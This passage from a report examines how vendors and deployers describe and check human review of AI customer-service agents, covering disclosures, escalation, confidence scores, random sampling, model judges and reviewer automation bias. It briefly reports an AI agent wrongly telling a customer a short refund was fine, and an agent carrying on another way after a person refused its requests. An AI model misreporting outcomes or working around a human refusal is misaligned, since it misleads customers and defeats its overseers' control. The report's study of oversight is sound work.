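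IBM's researchers hoped in 2018 that buyers would reward thorough documentation. If users did the same, we might expect more popular models to have fuller cards. The comparison gives no sign of this, but it isn't a strong test, because downloading a free model is different from signing a contract, and a card can mention "bias" many times without containing anything useful.

### Gaps in agent documentation and model cards

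*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to commercial customer service. It uses public information to fill in 45 fields for each of 30 widely used AI agents, including Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce and ServiceNow's agents. Eight of the fields cover safety, such as guardrails, test results and known incidents. The index found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 safety entries.

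The gaps were largest among the 13 products sold to businesses for automating their work, with 69 of 104 safety entries empty (66%), compared with 44% for chat assistants. An empty entry means that the researchers found no public information, but the company may still have done testing. Some vendors may share more with paying customers, as Genesys does with its cards, but a business still choosing a product would not see that information.

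Human control was better documented than safety, but the details could be surprising. According to Staufer and colleagues, Breeze, the agent builder from the sales and customer service software company HubSpot, requires approval for an agent's actions by default. But agents that start automatically, for example when a record changes, can run in the background without approval. HubSpot was also one of four developers for which the researchers found no documented way to stop a running agent.

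For many of the business products, the researchers couldn't tell from public information whether a deployer can monitor an agent's individual runs. Without that access, a supervisor reviewing a case afterwards might see the final reply but not that the software looked up the wrong order. The supervisor would then miss some errors and be unable to explain others.

Model cards contain even less about oversight. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) drew up 43 ethical requirements from published guidelines and other sources, and checked ten real cards against them. All ten described the quality of the model's data, training or results. None explained how anyone would ensure that the model stayed accurate over time, which is where the guidelines place human oversight. Ten is a small sample, and five of the cards had been praised in earlier studies. In fairness, developers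 who release a model often don't know who will use it, let alone who will check its output.

Even when documents contain definite claims, readers often can't check them. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury asked whether a reader could verify 61 claims from 16 public disclosures by 12 model makers, using only the material released with each claim. That was possible for 21% of them (about 13). The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test, and lack of access to the test setting. The percentage depends on Chaudhury's own scoring scheme, and another scheme would give a different one. The obstacles are familiar from the FactSheets, though, and they apply equally to a sentence like "a human reviews sensitive cases".

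### When a buyer can ask for more

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that a FactSheet is most useful as the start of a conversation, because vague answers help the buyer see what to ask next. If a vendor mentions mandatory human review, the agency can ask what the reviewers do. If another says that results depend on the use case, the agency can describe its own and ask again. A privacy specialist at one agency recalled a vendor that was willing to give imperfect answers because it felt safe in the relationship and knew the questions weren't a trap.

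In TechBetter's *New research*, Ravit Dotan, one of the researchers, therefore advises agencies to judge a disclosure by whether it is informative enough to start a conversation, and not to expect it to let them assess the product's quality. This is a sensible way to read a first document, but the standard is low, since the phrase "a mandatory human review process" would arguably meet it.

The evidence for the conversation theory is also weaker than the evidence for the gaps. It comes from interviews with people who had chosen to join a transparency initiative, some of whom the researchers reached through existing contacts. The study did not follow purchases to see whether asking again produced better answers. The researchers think buyers will also need other checks, such as pilots, system testing and independent audits.

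A conversation also requires a vendor willing to reply. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies in their index four weeks to correct the entries about them. By publication, only 23% had responded at all, and companies had given substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The companies didn't risk losing a sale by ignoring the researchers, who weren't buying anything.

A buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs. The DC government's *AI Procurement Handbook* places the FactSheet in the solicitation phase, when vendors are still competing for the contract. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, points out that some government contracts last a decade or more, and proposes making vendor fact sheets a condition of both award and renewal. The same timing would suit a contact centre, because the vendor knows that leaving would be expensive once service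 agents have learned the product and the centre's returns articles are stored in it.

A buyer's size helps only if the buyer uses it. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with employees in seven US cities, found that long-standing purchasing rules shape which AI a city buys and who has power over it. The employee who understands the risks may not be the one negotiating. The US federal government has far more buying power than any city, yet according to *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026), its December 2025 purchasing memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies little scrutiny to existing contracts.

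Buyers have more leverage over vendors when they must make disclosures of their own. Texas's technology agency has published a notice about its website chatbot, and Government Technology's *DIR Chatbot Notice Offers Look at AI Disclosure Expectations* suggests that this could make questions about testing and human oversight routine for suppliers. A vendor that can't answer makes it harder for the agency to complete a legally required disclosure. An insurer could make the same argument to its vendor if its regulator asked how it supervises its AI agent.

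A small retailer that subscribes online has almost none of this power. An hour spent answering its questions may cost the vendor more than the account is worth. The retailer could join with others, roughly as the cities did through the GovAI Coalition. Vendors that join the coalition's registry pledge to keep their FactSheets up to date and to share information proactively, which few towns could have obtained alone. A retail trade association could ask for a similar pledge.

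### How far the findings apply to customer service

These percentages can't be applied to other vendors. The vendors behind these 39 FactSheets submitted them to a coalition that promotes disclosure, so they are probably more open than average. They also seem to be smaller than the best-known customer service vendors, since eight of the nine vendor employees interviewed worked at firms with 50 people or fewer. Size could affect disclosure either way, because a large company has more staff to write good answers but also more lawyers who might remove them.

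The pattern seems to carry over. Microsoft's Copilot Studio card lists four measures of quality without scores, just as 18 of the FactSheets listed a measure without a number. Commercial vendors also face competitors, and most depend on the same few base models. Almost all the agents in the index use GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

Data may be an exception. FactSheet vendors answered poorly on training data, whereas Twilio is fairly specific about whether it trains models on a deployer's data. Twilio is answering a different, easier question, but business buyers had also been pressing vendors about privacy for some time before Twilio introduced its labels. Vendors may well become more specific about human review if buyers press them as persistently about it.

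A private company also has an advantage over a city when it asks a vendor for error rates or review records. Public records laws generally don't cover what a vendor sends to a private company, and the company can sign a confidentiality agreement before asking, so the vendor has much less reason to worry about competitors reading its answers. If the vendor still provides no numbers, it probably hasn't measured them or doesn't like the results.

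## How to turn a human-review claim into one that can be checked

A buyer would struggle to disprove the claim "A human reviews all responses", because "reviews" could mean anything from approving each response before it is sent to glancing at a dashboard. In *Model Cards for Support AI*, Shekhar, a founder of Robylon AI, which sells an email agent, warns vendors that this sentence "invites a question you may not want". Shekhar recommends stating instead which responses people review before sending, how they choose the ones they check afterwards, who can pause the software and how quickly a pause takes effect.

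A fuller set of questions also covers the reviewers' working conditions.

| Question | What a vague answer can hide |
|---|---|
| Which outputs do people review? | Staff check emails but not chats, or replies but not refunds |
| What triggers a review? | A rule picks out only angry end customers |
| Does it come before or after the output takes effect? | A supervisor finds the error a week after the money has gone |
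| Who reviews, and for whom do they work? | A contractor pays reviewers by the number of cases they close |
| What do they see? | The draft appears without the order record |
| How long do they have? | The queue allows a few seconds for each draft |
| What may they change? | They can edit the wording but not the refund amount |
| What record remains? | The system keeps only the final text, so nobody can tell whether a person changed it |

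The question about employers matters because pay may affect how people review. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment that Alibaba ran in August 2024 with 647 service workers on Taobao, its shopping platform. About half of them supervised an AI agent that handled standard requests. They were remote gig workers with about three chats open at once. Alibaba paid by volume for chats of the kind the agent could handle, whether the agent or the worker did the work, so anyone who stepped in did more work for the same pay. The experiment didn't test whether this discouraged workers from stepping in, but a buyer would want to know about such an arrangement.

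Reviewers' access to information also limits which errors they can catch. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) checked 8,680 factual claims from replies that human staff had written to users of a referral programme. They compared the claims with the knowledge base and records available to an AI agent that their company, T-Tech, was building. Those sources did not fully support about a quarter of the claims, often because customer records were missing or incomplete. A reviewer who sees only what the AI agent saw may be unable to check such claims.

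To see what complete answers look like, take an invented retailer whose AI agent handles 20,000 conversations a week, with one reply in each. Five service agents review its work, and each has 30 hours a week for the job. If the retailer means pre-send approval, it could replace "a human reviews all responses" with this:

> Every reply that the AI agent drafts goes into a queue, and the software cannot send it until a service agent accepts it. Five service agents employed by the retailer each review drafts for 30 hours a week. They see the end customer's message, the draft, the order record and the knowledge articles the draft was based on. At 20,000 drafts a week, they have an average of 27 seconds for each. They can edit, reject or replace any draft, and they can change the refund amount. The system records who made each decision and when, how long the draft was open, and the text before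 and after review.

An auditor could disprove the first sentence of this claim by finding a single sent reply without an approval record, and could check the staff rota to see whether five people had 30 hours each. The vendor can answer questions about the software, but only the retailer can answer those about staff and time.

### Pre-send approval in 27 seconds

The reviewers' 150 hours leave 27 seconds for each of the 20,000 drafts. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, a reviewer reads about 107 words in 27 seconds.

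The email from the owner of the broken kettle might have 60 words, the draft reply 90 and the relevant part of the returns article 150. Reading all 300 words takes about 76 seconds, not counting the time to open the order or correct the draft. The retailer would need 14 reviewers to allow 76 seconds for every draft.

One reply per conversation is also a generous assumption. Chats in the Alibaba experiment averaged about seven rounds of messages. If the retailer's conversations had seven AI replies each, reviewers would have less than four seconds per reply.

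But drafts don't all need the same attention. Suppose 15,000 of them answer simple questions about opening hours or delivery and take ten seconds each to check. The reviewers would then have 78 seconds for each of the other 5,000, enough to read the kettle case. Review that averages 27 seconds a draft can therefore still be genuine, but reviewers must skim most drafts, and a buyer should ask how they decide which ones.

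### Escalation and the errors no rule flags

Now suppose the retailer's AI agent replies on its own unless a rule flags the conversation for a reviewer. Of the week's 20,000 answers, 400 are wrong. The rules flag 40% of these, or 160, and the reviewers catch 70% of the 160, or 112. The other 288 wrong answers reach end customers. Reviewers let 48 of those through and never saw the other 240.

The retailer could truthfully report a catch rate of 70%, although its rules and reviewers together stop only 28% of wrong answers. Better rules would help more than better reviewers. Perfect reviewers would stop 160 wrong answers, whereas rules that flagged 80% of the errors would allow the existing reviewers to stop 224. A buyer needs to know both the reviewers' catch rate and the share of errors that the rules flag. The second is harder to measure, because someone has to search for errors in the conversations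 that the rules didn't flag.

Escalation gives reviewers more time for each conversation. If the rules flag 2,000 conversations, counting both right and wrong answers, the same five people have four and a half minutes for each.

Escalation rules often respond to something other than a wrong answer. Alibaba used one monitoring algorithm to detect frustration and another to detect requests that had moved outside the AI agent's range, but neither was designed to check whether an answer was correct. In the 11,069 chats Wang and colleagues analysed, all started by the AI agent under supervision, the algorithms escalated 44.1% for technical reasons and 8.6% because of the end customer's emotions. Workers took over another 12.3% on their own initiative, and the AI agent finished the remaining 35.0% alone.

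In one of their sample transcripts, an end customer who had paid 653 received a refund of 598. The AI agent said the refund had gone through and there was no issue. The end customer kept asking, and a worker took over and found that the refund had left out a service fee. Someone who hadn't compared the two amounts would probably have accepted the first answer.

Escalation rules triggered by frustration also bring people in late. After emotional escalations, ratings were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale than in similar chats that people handled from the start, and the share of end customers who came back about the same issue within a week was six percentage points higher. After technical escalations, neither measure differed detectably from chats that people handled throughout. Escalation therefore seems to work quite well when the software can't handle a request. The retailer's 240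 unseen errors are a different problem, because the software answered and nothing appeared to be wrong.

### Confident errors

A deployer might try to find those errors by having the software give each answer a confidence score and pass the conversation to a person if the score falls below, say, 80%. This works only to the extent that wrong answers get low scores.

We should expect some wrong answers to score highly. If a retailer changes its refund period from 14 days to 30 but doesn't update its returns article, the AI agent may accurately quote the old period. That answer matches its source, and the score doesn't measure whether the source is up to date.

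Other errors are guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers train and test models in ways that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, much as some exams do. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models from several developers usually reported less confidence in their wrong answers than in their right ones. But they were often still highly confident when wrong, so no confidence threshold would have cleanly separated right answers from wrong ones.

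Raising the confidence threshold for human review may improve accuracy only slightly. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers in which two small open models had at least 95% confidence. Discarding the least certain fifth of these answers raised accuracy among the rest by only 3.1 to 5.5 percentage points. A retailer that sent such answers to its reviewers could add thousands of conversations to their workload and still miss most of the confident errors.

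How the vendor produces the confidence score matters too. *LoMASA* (2026), which describes an assistant for preparing sales quotes, compared two kinds of confidence from the same model. Scores calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to its options differed from its real accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points when the model stated its confidence in words. The calculated score looks much better, at least where software chooses from a short list of options. The result may not apply to free-text replies, which aren't chosen from such a list.

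Some products let the model decide when to escalate a case to a human. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models on decisions such as loan approval and content moderation. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time also varied widely. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and about 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family.

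None of these tasks involved customer service, and newer models may be better at assessing their own answers. But the differences within one model family suggest that a vendor could change how many conversations reach people just by replacing the base model. Twilio has already replaced the one in Agent Copilot. A buyer can ask whether the vendor retests escalation after each replacement.

Escalation can be accurate when the reason for it is visible in the conversation. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that more than 90% of a triage agent's handovers were warranted, and that more than 90% of the cases that needed a person reached one. People in distress usually describe what has happened to them, but an end customer who has just been told the wrong refund period gives no such clue.

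### The right to ask for a person

Many deployers let end customers ask for a person. This helps, especially for people whose problems don't fit the software's categories, but it is a poor check on accuracy because it depends on the end customer noticing the error. If the AI agent wrongly promises the kettle's owner a refund, she has no reason to complain until the money fails to arrive. Some people who ask for a service agent will also have received a correct answer they didn't like.

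For the same reason, a high share of conversations closed without a person doesn't show that the answers were right. In T-Tech's live trial, the new AI agent closed 80.8% of conversations this way, compared with 63.3% for the bot it replaced. Because a closed conversation may not be a solved one, Stoianov and colleagues tracked repeat contacts separately and found that these fell as well. Experts who read some of the AI agent's conversations found at least one error in 9.3% of them, well below the old bot's 25.9%. A deployer that looked only at closures and requests for a person wouldn't have known how often the agent made mistakes.

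### What a random sample can rule out

Reviewing conversations afterwards can't stop the retailer's 400 wrong answers from reaching customers, but it can show roughly how many there are. A random 2% sample contains 400 conversations, and the five reviewers could spend 22.5 minutes on each, which is close to the time a thorough check takes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), trained reviewers took roughly 24 to 36 minutes per case to score retail and telecom conversations on a dozen measures and trace each error through the transcript.

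At the retailer's error rate, about eight of the 400 sampled answers would be wrong, enough to show a problem. Rarer faults are easy to miss. Suppose a fault affects 1 conversation in 1,000, or 20 a week. Each sampled conversation has a 0.999 chance of not having the fault, so the chance that a week's sample includes it at least once is 1 − 0.999^400, or about 33%. After four weeks of sampling, the chance rises to about 80%, but by then the fault will have affected about 80 end customers.

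If the reviewers find no faults, the retailer still can't conclude that there are none. The rule of three gives the highest plausible fault rate as about 3 divided by the number of conversations checked. This approximates the rate, r, at which there would be only a 5% chance of finding no faults in the sample. For 400 conversations, solving (1 − r)^400 = 0.05 gives a rate of about 0.75%, so a clean sample is compatible with as many as 150 faulty conversations a week. If reviewers recognise only 70% of the faults they see, the figure rises to more than 210.

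T-Tech's review is a good model for reporting such a result. Experts found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 1.6%. Even the top of that interval was well below the company's deployment limit of 5%. A buyer can accept that result and still object to the limit, since a 5% rate would mean 1,000 critical errors a week for the invented retailer.

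The calculation is valid only if the sample is random. Supervisors who pick conversations with low ratings will probably find more errors per hour, but they can't apply the resulting error rate to the other conversations.

A random sample may also contain very few of the cases that matter most. If 1,000 of the retailer's weekly conversations involve refunds, a 2% sample will include about 20 of them. Even if the reviewers find no errors in those 20, the refund error rate could be as high as about 14%. The retailer could instead check 300 random refunds and 100 other conversations. Finding no errors in those refunds would put the refund error rate below about 1%, but the retailer would know less about its other conversations.

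### When the reviewer is a model

Microsoft's Quality Evaluation Agent uses a model to read the conversations, which avoids the limits of a small sample. It scores service agents and AI agents against a form the deployer can write. Microsoft released it first for support cases, then for chats and calls in February 2026 (*General Availability of Quality Evaluation Agent’s conversation capabilities*).

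Microsoft's *Elevate support excellence with Quality Evaluation Agent* estimates that manual checks cover less than 5% of interactions and says the software lets teams evaluate ten times more. The company's *Building trust and consistency* promises "100% coverage". That figure holds if the deployer's evaluation plan includes every closed case. The deployer can also limit the plan to certain cases, such as those with poor satisfaction scores, so a buyer should ask to see it.

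Wide coverage could help reviewers find many more errors. Suppose a scoring model flagged 300 of the retailer's 400 wrong answers, along with 5% of the 19,600 right ones. The reviewers would have 1,280 conversations to read, with seven minutes for each. Those conversations would include 300 errors, compared with about eight in a random sample. A real scoring model might do much worse, but it wouldn't need to be very accurate to find more errors than random sampling does.

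However, the scoring model can only assess a conversation against the questions on its form. Microsoft's ready-made criteria cover communication, accountability, resourcefulness and empathy. In a sample scorecard in Microsoft's *Configure the Quality Assurance Agent*, a conversation scores 30 for empathy, 100 for everything else and 82.5 overall. A polite, helpful reply that gives the wrong refund period might score higher than 82.5.

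Deployers can add their own questions about accuracy. Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Customer Service* (2026), an August notice to administrators, scheduled a new feature for preview on 30 October. The feature checks answers against approved knowledge articles, which should help catch an AI agent that misquotes the returns article. If that article is out of date, the wrong answer will still pass, as it would with a confidence score.

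T-Tech saw a similar result with a model that scored how closely replies followed its staff's templates. Excluding ties, the model rated one version of the AI agent above another in 74.2% of comparisons. In a live trial, human experts found critical errors in 2.8% of that version's reviewed conversations, against 0.9% for the other version. Stoianov and colleagues had left factual accuracy to a separate measure, so the model's ratings were not meant to cover it. T-Tech deployed the more accurate version.

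Models also disagree with people when both answer the same question. A Microsoft blog post by kaiqi (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents*, reports tests on 600 synthetic conversations. An improved judging model agreed with people's pass-or-fail verdicts 75.7% of the time on whether the AI agent had done what the user wanted, while people agreed with each other 89% to 93% of the time. When one model scored an identical input 100 times, it gave 3 out of 5 in 40 runs and 4 in the other 60. For more objective questions, such as whether a reply was relevant, the best judging models were about as reliable as people. The tests used older models and did not cover the Quality Evaluation Agent, but a deployer could ask Microsoft for the same figures for that product.

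Models used as judges can overrate the accuracy of answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy, GPT-5.4 gave the answers an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while human raters gave them 1.24. The scores were much closer on whether the answers followed from the source material, which is easier for a model to check.

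On safety, model judges can instead be harsher than human reviewers. In telecom conversations, Singh and colleagues found that a human reviewer scored the handling of irreversible actions at 0.99 on average, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored it at about 0.2. This seems to be partly because the AI agent sometimes passed a risky request to a person, which was the right thing to do, and the judges counted this as a failure to finish the task. A deployer that adjusted its AI agent to raise its scores from such a judge could end up with fewer escalations.

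Microsoft's software lets supervisors approve, adjust or override the scores. It can also evaluate a conversation in progress and alert a supervisor, who can then join or transfer it and may catch some errors before they do harm. Microsoft's *Manage Quality Evaluation Agent* lists three staff roles that can complete an evaluation. These features only make review possible, so the deployer still has to specify how many evaluations its supervisors open.

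Microsoft's *The Key Facets of AI Evaluation in the Contact Center* recommends automated evaluation for routine monitoring and people for exceptions and matters of judgement. That division of work is reasonable, but supervisors who read only the conversations the model flags will never learn what it misses, so they also need to read a random sample of the ones it passes. The retailer's claim might then read: "A model scores every closed conversation. Supervisors read all those that score below 80, and a random 100 of the rest." It would be false to call this "human review of every conversation", because supervisors read only some of them.

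### When light review is enough

More review isn't always better. Under DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's formula, a person should decide whenever the probability that the AI is right falls below 1 − c/w, where c is the cost of a review and w is the cost of a wrong action.

Suppose a review costs the retailer 60p. If a wrong answer about opening hours costs it £2 in goodwill, a review is worth paying for only when the AI agent is less than 70% likely to be right. If a wrong refund costs £60, that threshold is 99%. An agent that is right 95% of the time should therefore answer questions about opening hours without review, but a person should check its refunds.

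The formula assumes that the reviewer is always right and that the retailer knows how accurate its AI agent is. If reviewers catch only 70% of errors, the threshold for opening hours drops to about 57%, while the threshold for refunds hardly changes. Paying for review is therefore even less worthwhile for mistakes that cost little when reviewers miss some of them.

The harm from an error depends partly on whether the retailer can undo it. It can easily add missing loyalty points later, but it may never recover money paid into a stranger's account. Shekhar suggests writing limits as numbers, such as refunds of up to £50 without approval, a named approver above that, and a cap of £500 per end customer per quarter. Without the cap, one person could keep claiming £50. Shekhar also advises vendors to state only limits that the code enforces.

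Minor errors still need some checking, because one cause can produce many of them. If the knowledge base has the wrong Sunday opening time, hundreds of people may make a wasted trip. A modest random sample is well suited to finding such faults. A fault that affects 1% of conversations has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 400.

The retailer could spend 50 of its 150 hours approving 1,000 refunds at three minutes each, another 50 on 1,000 other flagged conversations at the same pace, and the last 50 on a random 300 of the remaining conversations at ten minutes each. It could no longer claim that a human reviews all responses, but someone would spend three minutes on the kettle owner's refund before it went out. The retailer would need to check these figures whenever volumes changed, because if refunds doubled after Christmas and staffing stayed the same, each refund would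 get only 90 seconds.

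## How well people catch errors in AI drafts and recommendations

The closest experiment to pre-send approval comes from medicine, where many health systems use AI to draft doctors' replies to patients. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation in which Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 practising primary care physicians to review and edit 18 drafts. Four of the drafts contained serious errors: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on Covid vaccination, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency mistaken for a stomach bug.

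At least 13 of the 20 physicians (65%) missed each error. Five noticed the problem with the diabetic child, and only one corrected all four drafts.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed the error in each draft, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. From the edit logs, those physicians would appear to have reviewed the message properly.

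Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. With only 20 participants, the true catch rates could easily be 20 points higher or lower. The patients were also fictitious, and a physician might check a reply to a real patient more carefully, but might also have dozens of other messages waiting.

In live use, clinicians ignore most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses* analysed the logs of 75 health professionals in New York, who used the AI's drafts 19.4% of the time (2025). Better instructions to the model raised use from 12% to 20%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports low use in live pilots, with clinicians editing nearly every draft they sent. These findings are compatible with the simulation, since a doctor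 who ignores four drafts because they are too long may still miss a mistake in the fifth.

### Service agents and suggested replies

Studies in contact centres are much larger, though none of those below used planted errors. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that Alibaba ran in early 2024, before its trial of AI agents on Taobao, with 5,940 service agents who had been in the job for less than a year. About half received an assistant that suggested what the end customer's problem was and how to solve it. These agents could send a suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

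The service agents used suggestions in 21.5% of chats, and sent them unchanged about three times as often as they edited them. To estimate whether a suggestion was right, the researchers compared the issue it identified with the category the service agent recorded at the end of the chat. Service agents used 22.8% of the suggestions that matched and 19.1% of those that didn't, so they were almost as likely to use an apparently wrong suggestion as an apparently right one.

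In the same data, service agents didn't use 81% of the mismatched suggestions, but they also didn't use 77% of the matching ones. A vendor could present the first figure as a catch rate. Someone who rejected four suggestions in five at random would have a catch rate of about 80% without reading any of them, so a buyer who asks for a catch rate should also ask how often reviewers reject correct drafts. Researchers sometimes measure the two separately. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), an experiment with AI-written plans and drafts, distinguishes overreliance (accepting faulty output) from underreliance (doubting or correcting sound output).

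The Alibaba comparison is rough, and the real difference could be larger or smaller than 3.7 points. The researchers counted many generic suggestions, such as "How may I help you?", as mismatches, although sending one does no harm. A service agent who believed a wrong diagnosis might also have recorded it as the category, making the error look like a match.

The service agents with the best customer ratings were more sceptical of suggestions in general, but not clearly better at picking out the wrong ones. They used 19.7% of matching suggestions and 15.5% of mismatched ones, while the agents with the worst ratings used 40.4% and 37.0%.

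The main evidence in favour of suggested replies comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 agents who gave technical support for a business software company. Access to an AI assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% overall and by 36% among the least skilled fifth of agents. On average, neither the share of chats resolved nor customer satisfaction fell. In the manuscript, the researchers report that agents followed 38% of suggestions on average, counting replies they typed themselves if the wording was very similar.

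Both of those measures fell slightly for the most skilled service agents, but they followed more suggestions over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the suggestions may have distracted these agents or led them to accept an adequate answer instead of working out a better one.

Ni and colleagues found a similar decline among Alibaba's best service agents but favour a different explanation. These agents used the assistant least, so overreliance seems unlikely. When they did use it in a chat, they spent more time in other open chats and replied more slowly in the later stages of the original one. If divided attention explains the decline, getting better at spotting errors wouldn't have solved the problem.

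Across all the service agents at Alibaba, the assistant raised customer ratings slightly but had no detectable effect on how many people came back with the same problem. A deployer that tracked only ratings could therefore mistake more pleasant service for more accurate answers.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, affects professionals as well as novices. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites a study in which London police judged facial recognition matches correct at three times the actual rate. One reason may be that reviewers see the machine's answer before forming their own. Biro and colleagues suggest that physicians may have struggled to think of another diagnosis once the AI had offered a plausible one. Similarly, a service agent who reads "your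 14-day refund period has ended" may check the purchase date but not whether the refund period is still 14 days.

Reviewers also become less alert when errors are rare. Four of the 18 drafts in the physicians' experiment were faulty, and the researchers thought even that might have been few enough to reduce vigilance. Errors can be much rarer in a working product: T-Tech's experts found critical errors in under 1% of the conversation segments they reviewed. At that rate, a service agent who checks 100 drafts a day would see at most about one critical error a day, and could easily start to think careful reading is a waste of time.

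A better AI can therefore lower the catch rate. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 drafts are wrong and reviewers catch half of them, so 50 wrong replies go out. The vendor then improves the model until only 10 drafts are wrong, but the reviewers relax and catch just one. End customers are better off, with nine wrong replies instead of 50. But the reviewers now prevent only one error per 1,000 drafts, and the deployer may still describe its human review the same way.

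Time pressure should make checking worse, although the evidence from Alibaba is mixed. Service agents there took about six to eight seconds to adopt or reject a suggestion, far less than it would take to read the broken kettle case. In a survey of 834 of them, 67% said they tended to follow suggestions when they were busy, and only 9% when they had little to do. But in the experiment's logs, agents used suggestions less when they had more chats open. The surveyed agents may have misremembered, or agents with more chats open may have been too busy to look at the suggestions.

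Productivity targets give people a personal reason to hurry. At the software company, service agents earned bonuses for meeting targets such as chats per hour, and managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay. The study didn't test whether the bonuses affected how carefully agents checked suggestions. But an agent who spends two minutes looking up the refund period has less time for other chats, and may get no credit for preventing a complaint. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to AI assistants, also warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

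Fluent writing removes some of the clues people use to spot mistakes. A new employee who doesn't know the refund policy may write a hesitant or muddled email, but an AI draft that states the wrong policy reads as well as one that states the right policy. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, concluded that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one". The team found that physicians may spend longer correcting a draft than writing the reply themselves.

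Approving a draft is also easier than rejecting it. A service agent can often accept a draft with one click, but to reject it they have to find the right answer and write a new reply. Refusing an AI agent's action may not stop the agent, either. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on another way.

People may also stop reviewing if a product asks for approval too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents that work with computer files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the software act without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, some of which are among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These reports show that users may switch off an approval step or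 be unable to understand it, but not how often approval works, because people don't report incidents that a prompt prevented.

### What a low override rate can mean

The override rate is the share of all reviewed outputs that people change or reject. Deployers can calculate it easily from their logs, but the result depends on three things:

override rate = (e × c) + ((1 − e) × u)

Here e is the share of drafts that are wrong, c is the catch rate, and u is the share of correct drafts that reviewers change. The table shows three invented contact centres that each review 1,000 drafts.

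| Contact centre | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts caught | Correct drafts changed | Override rate | Wrong replies sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, careful reviewers | 25 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 5 |
| Weak AI, inattentive reviewers | 100 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 80 |
| Good AI, reviewers who mostly adjust the tone | 25 | 5 | 195 | 20% | 20 |

The first two contact centres have the same override rate, although the second sends 16 times as many wrong replies. A 2% rate could therefore reflect either an accurate product, as a vendor might claim, or rubber-stamping, as a critic might. The third contact centre appears to have the most active reviewers, but it sends four times as many wrong replies as the first.

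A fall in the override rate is just as hard to interpret. At Alibaba, service agents sent more and more suggestions unchanged over the four weeks, while the share they edited stayed about the same. At the software company, the agents who followed the fewest suggestions at first, under 20%, raised that rate by more than half by the fifth month. They may have learned that the suggestions were good or stopped looking for problems. The most skilled group also followed more suggestions, even though the quality of its work fell slightly, so growing acceptance doesn't necessarily mean growing accuracy.

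Setting a minimum override rate wouldn't solve this. According to Green, a decision should count as fully automated under several official guidance documents if people agree with the algorithm too often. Contact centre staff could meet such a standard by making trivial edits, such as changing "Hi" to "Hello". If the AI were right 99% of the time, a reviewer who had to reject 5% of its drafts would need to reject at least four good drafts for every bad one.

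The missing information is the share of drafts that are wrong. A deployer can estimate it by having someone else recheck a random sample of the drafts that reviewers approved, as well as the ones they changed. In the second contact centre, about 8% of the approved drafts would be wrong, compared with about 0.5% in the first.

### When overrides make results worse

People can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number of people in detention. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Courts are very different from contact centres, but a service agent who can overrule an AI could be similarly inconsistent, for example by refusing refunds to customers who write rudely.

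Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments in which, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that on complex reasoning tasks, AI systems can outperform people who have access to the same systems, but that such tasks don't reflect the breadth of clinical work. The same limitation applies to contact centres, where staff may know things that the software doesn't, such as that a courier's depot has flooded.

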